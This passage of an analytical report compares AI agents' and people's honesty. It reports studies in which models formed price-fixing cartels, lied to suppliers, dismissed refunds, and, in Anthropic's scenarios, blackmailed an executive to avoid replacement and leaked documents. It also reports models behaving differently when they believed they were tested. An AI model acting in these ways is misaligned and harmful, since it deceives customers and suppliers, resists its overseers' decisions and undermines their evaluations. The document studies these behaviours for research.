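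Andon Labs then ran 24 more games in other business simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. After adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 still wrote about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

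The agents often knew that price-fixing was wrong. In one run, Fable 5 called it unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices. Teaching these models the law would therefore not be enough to stop them.

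Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. These counts don't account for how many truces each model agreed to, and a model that agrees to more has more to break.

Breaking a truce hurts the rivals who kept to it, but it may help customers. If the truce was a promise not to undercut, breaking it meant lower prices. Opus 4.8 did more harm to customers by reliably keeping to price-fixing agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34% after one agreement and often threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price.

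None of the three models in the September tests colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. That is a large change from Opus 5, which came out two months earlier.

### Changes from one model to the next

Conduct has varied from model to model, with no steady trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude, citing ethics. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied and formed cartels. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found no case of it deceiving anyone. Lying to suppliers returned with Fable 5 in June and continued with Opus 5 in July. Opus 5.5 no longer formed cartels, but it still lied.

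OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. GPT-5.5 cited real prices and GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol lies to suppliers and has sold stock that it had promised to take off sale. Astra and Sol come from the same company and generation, so a buyer can't use either to predict how honest a particular model will be.

Developers' own tests can give a different impression. Anthropic's alignment assessment examines how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. In it, Anthropic rated Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview as slightly better. But Andon Labs considered Fable 5 a step back from Opus 4.8, and had caught Mythos Preview deceiving others in the vending business. A few days before reports of Opus 5's conduct in the Arena, TechFeed notes, Anthropic announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour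 among its recent models.

Both sets of results could be accurate. A broad assessment covers many situations, and in most of them a model has little to gain by lying, while Vending-Bench rewards a single goal for a whole year. A firm that wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers should give more weight to Vending-Bench because it more closely resembles that job.

The reasons models give for behaving well have also changed. When Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, it tended to cite the risk of punishment rather than ethics. In one case it considered whether rivals might report it, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and went ahead. If the risk of punishment was its actual reason for refusing, its good behaviour would be fragile in the Arena, where reports have no effect.

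### Did misconduct pay?

Some individual lies were clearly profitable, including the one that got Opus 4.6 a 40% discount. It's harder to find any advantage from lying in the final balances. The table shows the average balance of nine models when they ran the business alone, and whether Andon Labs caught them lying to suppliers in either version of the test.

| Model | Average balance, alone | Lied to suppliers |
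|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The three models that didn't lie averaged about $10,900, and the six that did averaged about $10,700. The honest models came first, sixth and last. This comparison is crude, because all three honest models come from OpenAI and the models differ in much more than honesty. But it suggests that lying matters less than general skill at running the business.

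Andon Labs attributes high scores to working steadily throughout the year and finding good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by switching to better suppliers. Agents can do all of this honestly.

Opus 4.8 is the best example of how honesty might reduce an agent's earnings. It earned much less than Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and Opus 4.8 didn't, which may explain some of the difference in prices.

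But most of its other problems had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left the machine nearly empty. It charged far more than its rivals for a Coke and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning, perhaps because it then ran out of room for its history less often. This improvement suggests that honesty was not its main problem.

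Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5 when each ran the only machine. Refusing to collude can't explain the gap, because neither agent had anyone to collude with. The gap is also smaller than the margin of plus or minus $2,094 that Andon gives for Opus 5's average.

Some press reports confuse the solo and Arena scores. TechRepublic gives $11,182 as Opus 5's record in a competitive test, but that was its average when running alone. Opus 5 broke the most truces and paid almost no refunds in the July Arena round, where TechFeed ranks it second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

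The refunds were a small expense. If GPT-5.6 Sol's $655 in refunds covers the same six runs, it paid about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 5 would have lost by a little more if it had paid as much, but it would still have finished well ahead of Kimi K3.

Other Arena results also don't show that misconduct helps agents win. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7, and Fable 5 came last despite proposing every cartel. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September while lying to suppliers, but its two opponents also lied.

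The sellers' total earnings are a better test of whether cartels pay than finishing order, since a successful cartel raises the earnings of all its members. The three sellers in July ended with about $17,600 between them, with Opus 5 in a cartel in every game. The three in September ended with about $26,600 without colluding. The September models were more capable overall, so this doesn't show that cartels were worthless to those who joined them, but it does show that sellers could make high profits without one.

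A better experiment would run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest. If the instruction hardly changed the model's balance, firms would have little reason to tolerate the lies. If the balance fell sharply, firms would be strongly tempted to leave the instruction out, and customers and suppliers would need some other protection.

### Does it matter that it was only a simulation?

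Manthorpe reported that Opus 4.6 agents often realized the business wasn't real. According to Futurism, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that models used to be confused about whether they were AI systems but now have a good grasp of their situation.

Agents sometimes used this knowledge as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Nobody loses money when an agent cheats a simulated customer, so this isn't good evidence that the agent would cheat a real one.

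The excuse that the customers were imaginary doesn't explain everything, because Fable 5 refused to defraud an equally imaginary insurer, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, rather than misconduct that does the most harm. Lies about prices and quiet agreements are certainly harder to spot than fraud. But the explanation may be simpler. A request to commit insurance fraud names a crime, which safety training probably covers directly, whereas a false quote in a long negotiation looks more like ordinary haggling. The two explanations make different predictions about whether the model would tell a lie that is easy to detect but looks like normal business.

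Agents can also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it suspected that the simulation might punish it. It might be less careful in a real shop with no obvious supervision. Simulations can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it would in real use. Excusing bad behavior because the setting seems simulated is also risky, since an agent can be wrong about whether its customers are real.

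Real shops have provided too little evidence to settle this question. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* had one Claude agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and another act as its chief executive. The business went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Those agents were poor managers rather than ruthless ones, but they were older than the models that formed cartels. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now has models start real online businesses and compete for profit, which would be a better way to study how they treat customers. However, the shops on its front page have made at most four sales each and all are losing money, so there isn't much conduct to study yet.

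### Pressure outside business

Anthropic tested a different kind of pressure in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It gave sixteen models from several developers a harmless goal and access to a fictional company's email. The models then read that the company planned to replace them, that its new direction conflicted with their goal, or both.

In one scenario, the agent could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. When both pressures were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, agents harmed the company itself by leaking confidential documents to a competitor. Either pressure alone was enough to make some models misbehave.

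These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would do such things in ordinary work, because Anthropic built the scenarios so that the agent had few other ways to protect its goal and placed the damaging information where the agent would find it. The models are also more than a year old. The study does show that an agent can act against its own principal, whereas the vending agents mostly harmed outsiders to make money for theirs.

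In the same study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said that it was being evaluated. This is the opposite of what Fable 5's excuse about imaginary customers would suggest. The model sorted the runs itself, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that an agent will behave better when the victims are real.

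Telling the models not to do specific harmful things reduced the misconduct in Anthropic's study but didn't eliminate it. Similarly, in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test in which AI systems manage other AI systems, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested, according to TechRepublic. The vending agents had no such instruction.

TechRepublic also mentions that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that an autonomous AI system carried out a multi-stage cyberattack. This alone isn't evidence that the system was pressed to reach a goal, which would depend on its instructions.

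Agents pressed to reach a goal could cooperate closely with each other and still harm outsiders. Suppose several agents broke into a company's systems to improve their test scores, and some gave up their own chances of success to help the rest. In a public goods game, this kind of sacrifice would look highly cooperative, even though the agents had harmed the company.

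## Would people given the same instructions behave better?

People refuse a direct order to cheat more often than the language models of 2023 and 2024 did. We don't know whether people would also cheat less than an agent when told only to make as much money as possible, because the studies of that situation tested only models.

The vending machine agents that ignored refund requests and the pricing agents that overcharged were working under orders to maximize profit. Most of the human baselines come from volunteers who divided small sums in a laboratory, with no employer and no target. A defender of the models can fairly say that this is the wrong comparison, because a shop manager with a profit target, a broker on commission or a debt collector with a quota may also be much less generous at work than in a dictator game. If a manager under the same orders would have refused the same refunds,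 the problem is the orders, and the agent is no less cooperative than a person.

### People acting through others

Experiments on delegation support part of this objection. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), principals repeatedly divided money with a recipient, either in person or by hiring another participant as their agent. Recipients got significantly less when principals could hire agents, and often close to nothing. Principals tended to pick the agents who would give the least, according to Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Agents who wanted more work therefore had a reason to give little, so principals didn't need to order them to.

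A model that gave away 10% of its principal's money would seem selfish compared with people who play the dictator game for themselves, but generous compared with many of the hired agents.

Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegating to artificial agents increased prosocial behaviour in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough between them to reach a target. Contributing can be in a player's own interest in that game, so even a selfish player may want to delegate to a cooperative agent.

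The form of the instruction also affects how honest the principal is. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed people ten die rolls on a screen and paid them 1 cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others passed the job to a simple program:

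- When people had to write down which number the program should report for each roll, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the program, about half were honest.
- When they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, gave nearly the same results. The program followed the dial setting, so these figures measure human choices, not an AI's. They suggest that people find "maximize profit" an attractive order partly because they can give it without mentioning cheating. When an agent given that order cheats, some of the dishonesty may come from the person who gave it.

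### The same order to cheat

Köbis and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a role-matched test. They asked 390 principals to write instructions, in their own words, telling an agent how to report the ten die rolls. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then acted as agents. Neither the people nor the model was told whether the principal had written for a human or a machine.

The human agents had a financial reason to obey. Each handled four instructions. The experimenters picked one at random and paid the agent 5 cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so if the principal wanted ten sixes, an honest agent would earn 10 cents instead of 50 if that instruction was picked. The chance of that was one in four, so refusing cost about 10 cents on average.

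In a second experiment, principals earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35% tax on whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. This time 869 people acted as agents. The table shows how often agents carried out requests to cheat as much as possible. Its figures come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

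| Task | Who loses from cheating | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | The researchers, who pay the bonus | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | The Red Cross | 26% | 61% |

Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. In a later run of the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

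This is good evidence that those models were more willing than people to cheat on someone's behalf, because both had the same instructions and task. The people who refused gave up money to protect an outsider, which was prosocial but uncooperative towards the principal.

It's weaker evidence about how employees behave. Losing a job is much worse than losing 10 cents, so employees might obey more often than these volunteers. They might also obey less often, because they could face prosecution. Firms can also choose whom they employ. When Köbis and colleagues let principals pick an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. A manager who wanted to cheat could presumably find staff more willing than the average volunteer.

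The experiment also doesn't cover the vending machine business, where nobody asked the agents to lie. An agent that obeys a request to cheat won't necessarily think of cheating by itself.

### Adding a prohibition

Köbis and colleagues tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages. The mildest said that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. A more specific message said that inaccurately reporting the die roll is a form of dishonesty. The strictest told the model it was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system prompt, which a firm can write in advance, or at the end of the principal's instruction.

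Every message, in either position, mostly stopped GPT-4 from cheating. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, cheating remained the most common response unless the strict ban came right after the principal's instruction. The milder messages worked better in the tax task, but mainly when they came after the instruction, and they worked less well with Llama.

Ending the request with a ban on cheating is the most effective remedy but also the least practical, because a dishonest principal is unlikely to include one. None of the human agents received these messages. Many refused to cheat without a ban, but we can't tell how many of the others a ban would have stopped.

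### Newer models

These models are now old, and some of their successors are much harder to talk into lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer service agents on a benchmark called KnownLieBench. Its 112 cases cover eight kinds of business, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In 64 cases the customer is in the right, for instance because the shop's policy entitles them to a refund on their card.

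Before each conversation, the model had to say what the customer was owed. The main results include only cases where it answered correctly, so a false denial was unlikely to be an honest mistake. The model then dealt with a simulated customer under one of two prompts. One gave it a business reason to prefer the company's outcome but didn't mention lying. The other told it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The table shows how often six of the models lied, averaged over customers with different levels of trust in them.

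| Model | Business incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Across all eighteen models, the average lying rate was about 25% with the incentive and 69% with the order to lie. MiniMax-M2.7 nearly always lied when told to but hardly ever on its own initiative, which is why the two need separate tests. The order to lie also came with a deceptive role and worked examples, so the gap doesn't come from the order alone.

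Five of the eighteen models were less likely to obey the order to lie than people were to obey requests to cheat in the die-roll task. Thirteen obeyed it more than 80% of the time. The comparison is rough, because people might be more reluctant to cheat a customer than to misreport a die roll. Still, a buyer can now choose a model that refuses orders to lie at least as often as the people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments refused to cheat.

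GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were also honest with suppliers in the vending machine tests. The same result in two very different tests makes it more likely that honesty is a fairly stable property of these models.

### Jobs that only models have done

KnownLieBench had no human agents, so it doesn't show how often a customer service employee with the same incentive would lie. The business simulations also lack a human comparison. Soltes and Jung's vending machine study covered 20 models, and the Harvard Gazette doesn't mention any human participants. Soltes nevertheless says that agents under cost constraints reproduce "the same myopic and biased behaviors we associate with people". The agents had to pay for the computing they used, so thinking cost them money. Some moved from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without reading them.

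An overworked clerk might well do the same, but finding out would require testing clerks in that position. In the full test, a person would need 50 to 100 hours to handle a simulated year of messages at a minute each. A shorter version with a handful of suppliers and refund requests would be enough to compare the clerks' honesty with the agent's.

Such a study would need to account for whom people think they are dealing with. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cheated about three times as often when dealing with a machine as with another person. People who knew that the vending machine's customers were programs would probably treat them worse than they would treat real customers, which would make the agents look better by comparison.

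We have no matching human figure for lies in negotiation either. Liang and Xu measured how often buyer agents misrepresented demand, but they didn't put people in the same position. To get a useful comparison, researchers would need to pay people to bargain with the same private information and count a lie only when the true figure was in front of them, as Andon Labs did for its agents. They would also need to count bluffs about a negotiator's lowest price separately from invented quotes, because many people consider such bluffs normal in bargaining.

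Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had no human participants either. Most employees who learned they were about to lose their job would presumably not blackmail an executive, but the scenarios didn't test this.

### Where the behaviour comes from

An agent might cheat because of its instructions, because of how its developers trained it, or because it imitates the business conduct described in the text it learned from. More than one of these could be true. The table gives an experiment that would help isolate each.

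| Possible source | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | Give one model the same job with and without the profit goal | It cheats much less without the goal |
| Training for success | Compare one model before and after training it to sell or persuade | It cheats more afterwards, under the same prompt |
| Imitation of people | Train two copies of a model on text with and without accounts of sharp business practice | The copy that never read them cheats less |

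*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports a version of the experiment in the first row in which the models reviewed documents instead of running a business. Eight models acted as financial assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign and a reassurance from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters but were still below the threshold for telling the board.

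Some prompts included an extra paragraph that made profit the primary objective and warned the model against both raising false alarms and missing serious risks. Across 3,600 trials, this paragraph reduced how often models recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Models also accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often. If the risks had been real, not reporting them would have harmed the company's workers and customers.

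When So repeated the experiment with documents from five other industries, models accepted the reassurance 65.8% of the time with the profit goal and 53.8% without it, so most of these dismissals would have happened anyway. Some may have been reasonable, because the signs were ambiguous. The goal raised the rate by more than 15 percentage points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model.

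A later experiment used four of the models, left out the warning about false alarms, and varied only the objective. The figures show how much more often the models accepted the reassurance with an objective than without one.

| Objective | Change |
|---|---|
| Maximize growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 points |
| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 points |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points |
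| Safety only | +0.6 points |

Adding safety to the profit goal made little difference, and the gap between those two rows could easily be due to chance. The paper argues that the models can't simply be following instructions, because an order to put safety first should then have made them more cautious. A simpler explanation is that the models may already treat safety as important when they have no other objective, so telling them to do so adds nothing, while a business goal gives them something to weigh against it.

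According to So, the models' behavior exactly parallels human motivated reasoning, the habit of finding reasons for a conclusion one already wants, but So tested no people. Researchers could easily give safety managers the same documents, with and without the profit paragraph. If the managers' recommendations shifted about as much as the models' did, there would be a strong case that people given the same instructions behave no better.

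Models also behave differently from each other under the same prompt, which instructions can't explain. KnownLieBench gave all eighteen models the same business incentive, and their rates of lying ranged from zero to more than half. Successive versions of Claude differed in how they treated suppliers and rivals in the vending machine business. But GPT-4 set different prices under two prompts that both gave it the goal of long-run profit, so the goal isn't the only part of a prompt that matters.

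**Training for success.** El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news. GPT-4o mini played the audience, 20 people with different personalities who chose between two versions of each text. In one method, the model learned from the texts that the majority preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. All the prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

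The trained models usually won more often, and their texts usually became more misleading. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-4o judged to have each problem, before and after training by the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
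| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Their "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300. The abstract pairs it with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. But winning an audience doesn't always require more disinformation, since Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell.

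Qwen's sales pitches are also hard to explain as a bargain. Misrepresentation increased under both methods, but the pitches barely sold better. Some of the extra falsehoods may have been a side effect of training and done nothing to increase sales.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found a stronger effect when it used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models, with the change in a listener's beliefs as the only reward. After training, the models used over 25% more misaligned strategies and made up facts more than four times as often per game. Liu and colleagues' trained seller, which lied about its lowest price, fits the same pattern.

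In KnownLieBench, by contrast, training small open models to favour the company didn't significantly increase their lying, whereas training them to be honest reduced it. The training was small in scale, so the study could have missed a modest increase. The rewards may also explain the difference, because a persuasion reward reinforces any falsehood that convinces the listener, while a model can often favour a company without saying anything false.

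These experiments show that rewarding a model for winning can make it less honest. They don't show that this is why commercial agents lie, because developers don't mainly train those agents to sell. Human salespeople on commission also learn from which pitches work, and none of these experiments measured how much their honesty declines over months of selling this way.

**Imitation of people** is the hardest source to test, because testing it would mean training large models from scratch on different text. The existing evidence is only suggestive. In Soltes and Jung's simulation, three agents formed a cartel, named it the Bay Street Triumvirate and called a member's price cut a "declaration of war". Others invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. In KnownLieBench, invented policies appeared in 82–96% of lies in every kind of business except debt collection. A model could plausibly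 have learned all of this behaviour from stories about business or records of customer complaints.

So's results fit this explanation too. An instruction to use "sound business judgment" contains no request to play down a risk, but it had about the same effect as an instruction to maximize profit. The models may have learned that people who use such language tend to accept reassurance. But they could equally have inferred that their principal wanted fewer alarms, in which case the instruction would be the source of the behavior.

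A cheaper test would keep the payoffs and rules the same and change only the setting, for example from a vending machine firm to a charity shop that needs to raise as much money as possible. An agent that imitates business people should behave better in the charity shop. If imitation is the main source of the bad behaviour, the claim that agents are less cooperative than people would be weaker, since the agents would be copying how some people already behave at work.

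### Does scale make the same conduct worse?

A critic can accept all of this and still argue that AI agents are more dangerous than people who behave the same way. Köbis and colleagues argue, for example, that even if machines were no more dishonest than people in any single task, they would make delegation easier and more frequent, so total cheating would grow.

Suppose a clerk handles 40 refund requests a day and wrongly refuses 5% of them, which is two. If an agent with the same error rate replaces 1,000 such clerks, it wrongly refuses 2,000 of its 40,000 requests a day. That is the same total as before, so customers as a group are no worse off. The total rises only if cheap agents lead to more transactions or take on work that nobody did previously, such as haggling over every small bill.

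Using identical copies of a model changes how harm is distributed. If 5% of clerks refuse every refund, a customer who gets one of them can call again and probably reach somebody better. If every shop uses the same model and there is a 5% chance that this model refuses every refund, the expected number of refusals is the same, but they affect either every customer or none. However, a developer can correct every copy with a single update, which is impossible with clerks. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

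The same lie can also do more damage if customers trust the agent more. In KnownLieBench, trust hardly affected how often the agents lied. But among the eleven models that lied most, about 18% of the lies told under a business incentive succeeded with distrustful customers, versus 58% with trusting ones. The customers were simulated, so real people may be harder or easier to fool.

Speed and copying matter more when agents are also more obedient than people. If a fraud needs ten employees to go along with it, and each independently complies with probability 42%, the rate for people in the die-roll task, all ten will comply about once in 6,000 attempts. Ten separate runs of GPT-4, at 93% each, would all comply nearly half the time. The one-in-6,000 estimate is too low for real employees, because they influence each other and a dishonest manager can choose them carefully. Even so, having some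 employees who refuse is a safeguard that a firm loses when it switches to an obedient model.

That safeguard depends on how cooperatively agents behave in each decision, which scale alone doesn't affect. An agent that lies in 5% of its deals is as honest as a person who lies in 5% of theirs, however many deals it makes. Scale is a good reason to hold agents to a higher standard than employees, but it isn't evidence that they behave less cooperatively than humans.
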